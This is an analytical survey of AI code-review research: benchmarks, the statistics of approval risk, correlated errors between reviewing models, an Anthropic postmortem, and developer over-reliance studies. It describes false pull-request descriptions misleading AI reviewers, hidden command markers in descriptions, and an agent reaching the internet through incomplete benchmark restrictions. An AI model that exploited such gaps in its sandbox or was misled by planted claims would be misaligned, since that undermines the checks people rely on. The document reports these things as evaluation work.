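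Yang and colleagues also compare people with agents. Humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and both together 82.1%. The 50% comes from building the benchmark with equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and bugs that escaped them, so it doesn't measure how well humans review. The 82.1% also depends on this mix, because it is the average of 100% for the caught bugs and 64.2% for the escaped ones. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

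CRBugBench's results are far better than the one-third in CR-Bench, but GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, scored about the same on both. It found 33.7% of the known bugs in CR-Bench when it could revise its own review, and 33.8% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench in its top ten findings. The match is partly luck, since the agents in CR-Bench saw only the diff and those in CRBugBench could search the repository. But it suggests that much of the difference between the benchmarks' results comes from newer models and the easier bugs in the other half of CRBugBench.

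The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's two private repositories, which average more than 100,000 source files each, compared with about 3,000 in the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the private repositories' bugs were visible in the diff, against 46.1% of the open-source ones, and the researchers calculate that this explains about a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may be because the models saw the public repositories in training, including the bugs and their later fixes, whereas they can't have seen the private ones. The lower results are probably the better guide for a company that wants to know how an AI reviewer would do on its own code.

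### Which bugs agents miss

The researchers used a regression to separate the effects of factors such as the size of a change, its type and the kind of bug. They reported the results as odds, the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it.

Whether the bug was visible in the diff made the largest difference. A reviewer's odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds of finding a hidden one, meaning a bug that required knowledge of the project, a look at other files or a run of the program. The shop's invoicing bug would count as hidden. At that ratio, an agent that finds half of the hidden bugs would find 72% of comparable visible ones.

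Defects were harder to find in large diffs than in small ones, and harder to find in diffs that mixed source code with tests and configuration files. Surprisingly, the odds of detection were about half as high for pull requests that fix a bug as for those that add a feature, which would turn a 60% chance of detection into 44%. The researchers suspect that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it might break. The programming language and the size of the repository made no significant difference once the statistical model accounted for the size of the diff.

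Agents were more likely to find severe bugs than minor ones, with odds 1.9 times as high. In CR-Bench, GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, finding 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium ones. Agents did worst with usability problems. Human reviewers were comparatively better at finding maintainability problems and worse at finding severe bugs.

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it but not recognised what was wrong. Six of the strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and reported the actual bug in 56.2%. In about 15% of runs they opened the file but reported nothing there, and in 24% they reported only a different problem in it. More searching would help with few of these failures.

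Running the program might have shown it, but agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps, which led it to bugs that other models missed. In a review of GitExtensions, a graphical tool for working with Git, it installed the necessary development kit and proved that a file was missing from the finished package. For yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and found that the new code could handle only two of the nine it tested. It could fetch those pages because the benchmark's restrictions on internet access were incomplete, although the researchers found no cheating when they checked the agents' logs with AI help.

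Agents also accept what authors write about their code. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do it, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

A confident description can mislead human reviewers too, but here all the models made the same mistake, so a second AI reviewer would not have helped. A dishonest author could also easily exploit this weakness by writing a false description. Cloudflare's system removes markers that could hide commands in a description, but this doesn't protect against false claims in ordinary sentences.

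### What extra computing buys

A team can get more thorough reviews by paying for more reasoning. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, from the lowest setting to the highest, its recall rose from about 36% to 57% and its cost rose 23-fold.

Changing the instructions was much cheaper. Copilot's standard prompt tells the model to report only important findings. Replacing it with one that requests a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, raised Opus 4.8's recall in the top five findings by 5.8 points and the cost by only 10%. It seems that Opus 4.8 had been detecting bugs but leaving them out as too doubtful or too minor. Its reviews also grew from 2.8 findings to 4.7, which gives developers more to read. Opus 5's recall in the top five did not improve, even though its lists grew from about six findings to ten.

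Combining several reviews was expensive for what it achieved. Using another agent to merge five independent GPT-5.6 Sol reviews raised recall by 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. Pooling three reviews from three different models did no better than pooling three from the same model, even though different models might be expected to miss different bugs.

The best way to save money was to choose a smaller model. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost. A smaller model may be the sensible choice for a small, low-risk change.

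### False alarms and unknown bugs

CRBugBench does not measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote 6.3 findings per review, and usually at most one could match the known bug. The other five or so might be real bugs that nobody had recorded, true but trivial remarks, or mistakes. They affect the score only if they push the right finding out of the top five. Two agents with the same recall could therefore waste very different amounts of a developer's time.

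Every task also contains a bug, so an agent that flags every change would not be penalized for false alarms. In a real project, it would bother people about many changes that are fine. To measure false alarms, researchers would need pull requests known to be free of defects. Such a collection is even harder to build than a list of bugs, because a fix confirms that a bug existed, while a change that has caused no trouble for a year may still contain one.

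The 71.9% figure measures recall only for known bugs, so its relation to recall for all bugs is unknown. If the undiscovered bugs are mostly subtle, recall for all bugs is lower. The selection also favours clearly described bugs from mature, popular projects. The researchers recommend that teams build benchmarks from their own past bugs, which would at least test reviewers on the kind of code those teams write.

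### Bugs that reached users

A company can also test its AI reviewer on bugs that caused incidents, rather than on a sample of all the bugs its developers fixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached production.

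This is a harder test than CRBugBench, since these bugs had got past all of Anthropic's checks at the time. Catching a third of them would be valuable. But this is Anthropic's figure for its own product, and the company doesn't say how many bugs there were, what counted as catching one, or how many false alarms the same reviews would have raised. Not defining a catch is a serious omission, because someone who knows what went wrong can easily recognise the bug in a vague warning that would have meant little to the developer at the time. The developer would also have had to act on the comment, which is far from certain given the acceptance rates.

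Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, repeats the figure in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* and adds that the company's review agents must write a proof that each finding is valid. Like Cloudflare's filter, this requirement may remove true findings along with false ones, especially true findings that are hard to prove.

A larger test with a clearer method used bugs from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Sashiko is an open-source AI reviewer that reads the patches (proposed changes) that kernel developers send to their mailing lists. Its developer, Roman Gushchin of Google, tested it on 1,000 recent bugs. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a bug fix to name the commit that introduced the bug, so Gushchin didn't have to infer it with git blame. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review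 of Linux kernel changes)*, reports that Sashiko found 53% of the bugs using the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. A couple of months earlier, it had found just over 30%.

Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. The sample was chosen that way and leaves out the bugs reviewers caught, so it doesn't show that Sashiko is better than they are. It does show that Sashiko would have caught some bugs they missed. Gushchin also kept bugs that are almost impossible to spot by reading, such as some build failures and performance problems, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. For comparison, Opus 4.6, from about the same time, found 36.4% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench, but there it wrote short reviews from general instructions, whereas Sashiko works through several stages and has special instructions for many parts of the kernel.

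The 53% is still a developer's measurement of his own tool, and a single review may do better or worse. According to its documentation, Sashiko can miss a bug that it found on a previous run with the same input, or find different bugs.

Gushchin found false alarms much harder to measure. He writes that Sashiko is rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks, and he asks for a vetted set of faultless commits to test it on. The documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of them as a grey area. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites a less favourable evaluation, which found 16 incorrect reviews in 48 threads. The two figures may be compatible, because a review can contain several findings. If one wrong finding makes the whole review incorrect, a third of reviews can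 be incorrect even though far fewer than a third of findings are.

Some of Sashiko's findings are also out of scope, like the old bug that Anthropic's reviewer found in TrueNAS. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, sorts 466 findings from the memory management mailing list by searching for typical phrases. It reports that about 9% concerned bugs that predated the patch. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A test like Gushchin's, which looks for the bug that a patch introduced, would not count such a finding even if it was correct and serious.

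Wu and colleagues report that only 21.2% of Sashiko's review emails get a reply, and that kernel maintainers, who decide which patches go in, confirmed 9.3% of its text-only reports. Most of the other 90.7% got no answer, so they weren't necessarily wrong. When the researchers attached a small program that triggered the reported bug, maintainers confirmed 69.4%. Part of the increase comes from selection, because it is easier to write such a program for a bug that exists. But maintainers can also run the program to check the report, instead of having to judge it from the text alone.

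## What a machine-written approval is worth

Suppose an AI reviewer approves the shop's change to its delivery rule. The team argues for merging the change on the grounds that it is probably safe, since the reviewer reported no serious problem and probably would have reported one if it existed. The team also argues that the reviewer's different blind spots gave it a real chance of seeing what the developer and the tests missed.

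The shop's change isn't safe, because the invoicing code still applies the old rule. The team has received a false approval, which is an approval of a change with a defect the review should have stopped. One false approval doesn't refute the argument, since the conclusion is only that the change is probably safe. That probability depends on the premises, each of which can be false.

A reviewer can find a serious bug and still approve the change, so an approval doesn't show that the reviewer found nothing serious. Cloudflare's coordinator, for example, can drop a true finding as doubtful before it decides the verdict. A model can also contradict itself within a single answer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models whether short pieces of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, met their specifications. The models had to give a verdict before a reason, and in 15 answers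 the reason supported the opposite verdict. One circuit was supposed to output 1 when its two inputs were equal. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave the verdict "correct" and then explained that the circuit did the reverse and was buggy, so software that read only the verdict would have approved it.

### How far a clean review lowers the risk

If a payments team submits 1,000 changes and 100 of them contain a serious bug, an AI reviewer that flags 64 of those 100 approves the other 36. If it also raises a false alarm on 20% of the 900 clean changes, it approves the remaining 720. Of its 756 approvals, 36, or 4.8%, are false, so an approved change is about half as likely to contain a serious bug as an unreviewed one, at 10%.

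In general, let b be the share of changes with a serious bug, m the share of those bugs that the reviewer misses, and f the share of clean changes on which it raises a false alarm. Then

risk after a clean review = (b × m) / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)).

Only the 64% was measured. It is the recall that Yang and colleagues found for Claude Opus 5's top five findings on bugs that human reviewers had missed. An approval system withholds approval only if it both finds the bug and rates it as serious, so its recall is probably lower. The 10% and the 20% are assumptions, and both vary from team to team.

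| Changes with a serious bug | Bugs flagged | False alarms on clean changes | Risk after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 64% | 60% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 64% | 20% | 0.45% |

False alarms lower the value of an approval as well as trying developers' patience. A reviewer that flags 64% of faulty changes and 60% of clean ones barely distinguishes between them, so its approval is almost no evidence that a change is clean.

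The share of faulty changes has the largest effect on risk. If only 1% of another team's changes are faulty, perhaps because it mostly edits help pages, the same reviewer leaves a risk of 0.45%. To match that through better reviewing alone, the payments team would need its reviewer's recall to rise from 64% to about 97%. Even if the help-page team approved everything unread, only 1% of its approvals would be wrong, which is still a lower rate than the payments team has with its reviewer.

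A company that lets a machine approve only low-risk changes can report very few incidents however good or bad the reviewer is. Choosing low-risk changes is a sensible precaution, but the low incident count is then due to that choice. To find out what the reviewer adds, the company would have to compare approved changes with similar ones that nobody reviewed, or submit changes with known bugs and count how many the reviewer approves. If developers start sending harder changes through the same route because approval is quick, the risk will rise even though the reviewer has not changed.

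### Experiments with yes-or-no verdicts

An approval is a yes-or-no verdict on a whole change, and benchmarks that count findings test that only indirectly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested verdicts on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. Five models read the requirement and a single solution, then judged without running the code whether it met the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the well-known models in the test, accepted 0.6% to 6.9% of the buggy solutions, depending on the tasks and the prompt. It rejected 26% to 62% of the correct ones.

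Most of the errors are rejections of correct code, and the prompt can increase that share. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, for an explanation and a corrected version cut the number of buggy solutions it approved on one set of tasks from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct solutions it rejected from 184 to 451. A team can make approvals safer this way, but it will get far fewer of them.

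Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for wrongly rejecting code. In 48%, the reason given was an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would trigger it. In another 14%, it was a violation of a requirement that nobody had stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the wrongful rejections came mostly from faults that didn't exist rather than from fussiness.

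Mahmud tested newer models and found the same tendency. The experiment used 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each pair containing a correct and a buggy module with the same specification. The models saw one module at a time. The last column below applies the formula to Mahmud's error rates for five of the twelve models, assuming that 10% of the submitted modules are buggy.

| Model | Buggy modules passed | Correct modules rejected | Risk after approval |
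|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.1 rejected more than half of the correct modules, but its approvals were almost as trustworthy as those of Claude Haiku 5.5. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the twelve models that missed more than 3.5% of the bugs. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none, but it was tested on only 114 buggy modules, so its true miss rate could still be around 3%.

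These figures suggest that most of the models deserve more trust than the 36% miss rate in the payments example would suggest, but there are several reasons not to apply them to pull requests. Each module was small and came with a written specification, whereas nobody gave the shop's reviewer a document saying that invoices must follow the website's delivery rule. Most of the bugs came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are much weaker than the best reviewers in the test. Most importantly, Mahmud kept a buggy module only if it failed its testbench, the automated test for that design. Continuous integration would have stopped such a bug anyway, so the experiment provides little evidence about bugs that pass the tests, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

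The kind of bug also affects how often models approve faulty code. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud could compare the real bugs with artificial ones made by changing a single operator in correct code. The twelve models together passed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, so tests with planted bugs may make approvals look about three times as safe as they are.

A rejection can also be right by luck, since a model that rejects most code will reject most buggy code whatever its reasons. Mahmud had two other models judge the explanations, and a person checked every one they called false. Of the correct rejections, 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. A developer who investigates an explanation that makes no sense and finds nothing may well overrule the rejection and merge the bug.

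Models often wrongly pass code because they weren't given the information needed to find the fault. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 37% of wrongful passes to wrong behaviour that the model failed to detect, such as a missing check that the task description had explicitly asked for. In another 32%, the model lacked the information that the function needed particular code from elsewhere in the project. The shop's false approval belongs in the second group, since nothing in the changed line is wrong.

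### Whether confidence helps

The evidence that a reviewer's confidence tracks its accuracy is poor, so a team has little basis for accepting the confident approvals and sending only the rest to a person. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and compared the findings of several AI reviewers with them. Reviewers from outside the author model's family labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones. Some of the false ones may have been real errors that nobody had planted, so the label may be a better guide than these figures suggest.

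Asking the same model several times also reveals little uncertainty. Mahmud drew five answers from each of three models for every module and took the majority verdict. The models gave five identical verdicts on 93% to 94% of the modules, and voting never improved their accuracy. When a model was wrong, it usually gave the wrong verdict all five times.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models shared some wrong answers on 46 difficult science questions, and that both gave them consistently. All four models tested were wrong on six of the questions. The sample is small and doesn't involve code, but it shows that neither consistency nor agreement between different companies' models guarantees a correct answer.

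Models can sound just as sure when they report problems in harmless code. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) asked three models to find security problems in a file whose only line writes a fixed message to the error output. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each listed four named types of weakness and GPT-4.1 listed two, none of which was a real problem.

One remedy is to make the model reason before it decides. When Mahmud asked for the reason before the verdict and told the models to trace the logic step by step, the accuracy of three weaker models rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected correct code less often. The step-by-step instruction didn't help when the verdict still came first. All 15 of the self-contradicting answers came out right in the new order. Jin and Chen also had their models give the verdict before the explanation, which may be partly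 why explanations helped so little there.

### What two checks are worth when their errors coincide

Suppose the payments team adds a second AI reviewer that also misses 36% of serious bugs, and merges a change only if both approve it. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss 0.36 × 0.36, or 13%, of the bugs. But the two may have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. With a correlation of r between their misses, the share that both miss is

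m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Of the team's 100 faulty changes, 13 get past both reviewers if their misses are uncorrelated, and 24 do if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, both reviewers miss the same 36 changes, so the second adds expense without catching anything more.

A careful author also removes the bugs it notices before submitting a change, so the reviewer sees only the ones the author missed. If the reviewer has the same blind spots, its recall is lower on these bugs than on bugs in general. If that recall falls from 64% to 40%, the payments team's risk after a clean review rises from 4.8% to 7.7%. Tests written by the code's author have the same problem. For example, the shop's developer tested the price on the website because that was the part she had thought of.

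This worry is most obvious when the same AI model writes and reviews the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a user who objected that having Claude review its own code didn't meet even a minimum safety standard. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share an architecture, training text and reward signal, so they aren't independent judges and together miss nearly as much as either does alone. It also argues that without a specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. All of this makes correlation likely but doesn't establish how strong it is, and that determines where the combined miss rate falls between 13% and 36%.

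*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. According to Song's summary, they did so about 60% of the time on one public leaderboard. Related models agreed more often, but so did some with no known connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so shared errors may remain a problem as reviewers improve.

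*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given on about 14% of the questions.

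These tests are multiple-choice, so models that err have only a few wrong answers to choose from and would often agree by chance. A false approval instead requires two reviewers to overlook the same bug, as happened with the Selenium change in CRBugBench, which every model approved.

**AI review of AI code.** Belozerov and colleagues tested whether models handle human-written code better than AI-written code. They collected 56 security flaws from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, 25 in code the developers had pasted in and 31 in code written by OpenAI's older models. They conclude that all three models did slightly better on the human-written code, but by their own counts Claude Opus 4.1 did not.

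| Model | Flaws detected in human-written code | Flaws detected in GPT-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76% | 84% |

OpenAI's models did worse on code from OpenAI's earlier models, while Anthropic's did better on it. Blind spots shared by a company's models would produce this pattern. But the difference for each model is at most about three flaws, and the detection rates across all three models are nearly equal, at 83% and 81%. A year earlier, GPT-4o found 80% of the flaws in human-written code and only 45% of those in GPT-written code, but the samples contained just 10 and 22 flaws. The newer models may have closed most of that gap, or, as Belozerov and colleagues warn, they may have seen the study's data in training.

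### Whether a second look can be made independent

Defenders of AI review reply that even when the same model writes and reviews the code, it can do the review under different conditions. A team can start the review in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code, or give the reviewer different instructions. The team can also use a different model for the review.

Some evidence supports reviewing code in a fresh session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate patches for correctness from 0 to 10. The models rated their own patches as more correct than identical ones attributed to other models. The baseline was their ratings of the same patches with no attribution, so hiding who wrote the code should remove much of this favouritism.

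It's less clear that a fresh session helps a model find more errors. In Song's study, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces and reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new session that showed only the finished piece. Reviews in the new session had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference well within chance. The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. A second review within the same conversation did worse than a single review in a fresh session.

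A reviewer's bias towards its own work may also matter less than how strict it is. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents scored 117 research papers that the agents had written. OpenAI's Codex gave the lowest scores to every agent's papers, including its own, and Kimi Code gave the highest. Their average scores differed by 2.8 points, far more than any effect of self-favouring. If the same is true of code, a team that replaces its reviewer with a more lenient model from another company may get more false approvals, even though it has removed the conflict of interest.

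New instructions can help a model find flaws in its own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of code with security flaws confirmed by a theorem prover, and asked the model that had written each piece to review it for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable, so they could evidently recognise flaws they had failed to avoid while writing. This is encouraging for self-review, but the models were asked specifically about security, which a general request to approve a pull request doesn't do. The 79% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the models flagged clean code, because a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

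*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another company's model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to the same 116 programming-contest problems, then each reviewed both sets of drafts without running them. The reviewer had to return either the draft unchanged or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether the returned program worked.

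| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failures on a second reading, so an author and reviewer that share a model don't miss all the same errors. Claude fixed a few more of those failures than GPT-5.5 did. But on Claude's drafts, GPT-5.5 fixed no more failures than Claude did and broke four times as many working programs. These results fit a difference in ability better than a benefit from diversity itself, with a strong reviewer helping a weaker author and a weaker reviewer hindering a stronger one. Claude had only ten failing drafts, so the comparison on its drafts is very rough. The task also differs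 from approval, because a reviewer that must submit a program may be more likely to rewrite one that works.

Song comes closest to measuring the correlation itself. One review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one by GPT-5.4 with the same prompt found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain over two Claude reviews may have come largely from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

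Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, or 43% of the total. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 36% of the errors. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, some of which arises because certain errors are hard for anyone to find. If the misses of the payments team's two reviewers had the same correlation, about 20% of serious bugs would get past both, compared with 36% for one reviewer and 13% for two independent reviewers.

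The estimate is shaky because it comes from a single pair of reviews. The texts were in Korean, only a third of them were code, and a program counted errors as found by matching locations and keywords. On the code alone, Claude's fresh review had a higher F1 than any other model's review. CRBugBench, which has far more code, found no advantage in pooling reviews from different models over pooling reviews from one model.

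How a team combines the verdicts also matters. A majority vote lets two mistaken reviewers overrule one that has found the bug, as happened with the legal questions. In Mahmud's test, a vote among three models from different companies did no better than the best single model. A team can instead require unanimous approval, so that one objection blocks the merge. This catches every bug that any reviewer flags, but it also blocks every clean change that any reviewer wrongly flags. If two reviewers each raise a false alarm on 20% of clean changes, and their false alarms are independent, together they will block 36% of clean changes. Reviewers whose errors are independent are less likely to all miss the same bug, but they block more clean changes than reviewers whose false alarms overlap.

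### A bug that passed every check

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of the reasons for what it was doing, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

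Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, states that the change got past several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests (which check small parts of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole), and an automated verification step. Anthropic's staff had been using the product too. After the complaints came in, the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

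If six checks each missed 36% of serious bugs independently, only about one in 460 would get past them all. A company that merges enough changes would still occasionally see this happen, so a single escape doesn't prove that the checks' errors were correlated.

The way the bug stayed hidden is better evidence. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a test wouldn't include such a session unless someone thought to add it. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tried the version customers were using. The bug also involved the interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature, and the code for these was spread over several repositories. Several checks could therefore fail together for lack of the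 same information, whether a person or a machine carried them out, and a reviewer from another company would have lacked it too.

Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests, this time with all the repositories it needed. The reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6, so the extra context was not enough for the older model. Whether Opus 4.7 needed that context is unknown, because the postmortem includes no run of that model without the extra repositories. The postmortem also doesn't include how often Anthropic repeated the test or what else the reviewer flagged. Anthropic has since begun giving its reviewer access to additional repositories.

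The same postmortem covers two other changes that made Claude Code worse, and they are harder to classify. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the program respond faster, then reversed the decision in April because users preferred better answers. The code did what the company wanted, so an approval of it would have been false only if the review was also supposed to judge the product decision. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader evaluation that ran the model with and without the instruction then found a 3% drop in performance on one measure, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. A reviewer could not have found that drop by reading the diff, which would have looked like a reasonable request for brevity.

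## How far developers rely on AI code suggestions

Human reviewers missed the Claude Code bug too, and an AI system's mistake often does harm only because a person lets it through. Researchers have studied how developers handle such mistakes by giving them code suggestions from an AI assistant, which they can keep or reject.

### Reliance, trust and four outcomes

Developers rely on an AI assistant when they act on its output, for example by keeping its code and building on it, or by letting an agent run a command they haven't read. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, such as the belief that the assistant's code will work. A developer may accept code unread late on a Friday even though she distrusts the assistant, or trust it and still check every line because her employer insists.

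A developer saves time by accepting a correct AI code suggestion and avoids a bug by rejecting a wrong one. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, after which she has to spend time writing the same code herself.

An acceptance rate mixes these outcomes. Suppose three developers each get 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right.

| Developer's habit | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate |
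|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything and judges correctly | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Falls for every plausible mistake and distrusts unfamiliar code | 60 | 20 | 80% |

The third developer both over-relies and under-relies on the suggestions. An acceptance rate shows over-reliance only when it is higher than the share of suggestions that are right. If these developers had accepted 95 suggestions, at least 15 of those would have been wrong, because only 80 were right. Learning more requires finding out which suggestions were right without using the developers' decisions as evidence.

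### Two early experiments on security

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks and analysed five of the tasks. Thirty-three people, chosen at random, could query an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of solutions in which the researchers found no security mistake.

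| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

These gaps are uncertain despite their size, because the control group had only 14 people and each counts for seven percentage points. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for background, the odds of a secure solution were roughly half as high with the assistant, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper also gives two figures for the share of control solutions that an attacker could exploit through the database query, 7% in the text and 21% in the table of results. If 21% is correct, the difference from the assisted group's 36% could easily be due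 to chance.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to have the least secure code. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Trust may have made people careless, or people who knew little about security may have had no reason to doubt the assistant's answers.

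One participant's session shows that a developer can check a suggestion and still over-rely on it. The assistant's code for signing a message lacked an import statement, and the participant worked out from the error messages which library to load. The participant then wrote tests that checked whether the signing worked but not whether it was secure, saw them pass, and submitted the code with a security flaw.

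*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reported a milder result. The researchers gave 58 participants, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. A random half saw suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. The researchers then spent a total of 66 hours reading all the submitted code for security bugs.

The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 10% more severe bugs per line in the assisted group. Among functions that compiled, the assisted group stayed within that margin (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line, but the evidence that it stayed within the margin was slightly too weak (p = 0.06). The assisted students also finished more of the program, so they had more severe bugs in total (451 in 204 compiling functions, compared with 290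 in 139 for the control group), at almost the same rate per function.

Suggestions supplied about a third of the assisted group's code and 36% of its bugs, so they were roughly as buggy as what the students wrote themselves. The students often accepted suggestions that contained bugs. In one common mistake, the program stored the location of an item's name instead of copying the name, and could later read memory it had already released. This bug first appeared in a suggestion in 17 of the 24 assisted submissions that had it. One student saw it in 20 suggestions, accepted ten of them and submitted a program that contained it five times. A group can therefore over-rely on an assistant and still write code no worse than a control group's, if people make similar mistakes without help.

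The two experiments' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different tasks and measures. Perry and colleagues set short tasks, mostly in Python and JavaScript, in which working code can still be unsafe. Sandoval and colleagues set one longer project in C and looked mainly for memory-handling errors. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task. They counted solutions without any security mistake, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line and allowed a margin.

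The working conditions also differed. Perry's participants had two hours and asked the assistant questions in a separate window, while Sandoval's had two weeks, a ready-made set of tests, and suggestions that appeared in the code itself. The participants differed less, as about 85% of Perry's were students and the rest were professionals from four companies. Both experiments used models that are now many generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

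### How programmers check suggestions

Observational studies from the same period suggest that developers spend much of their time with an assistant checking its work. According to Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Mozannar and colleagues studied sessions of 21 developers using GitHub Copilot and found that they spent 38% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, debugging and testing, and editing code. Barke and colleagues observed developers using Copilot in two ways, to write faster and to find out what to do next. Checking is probably harder in the second case, since a developer who doesn't yet know what the code should look like has less to compare the suggestion with.

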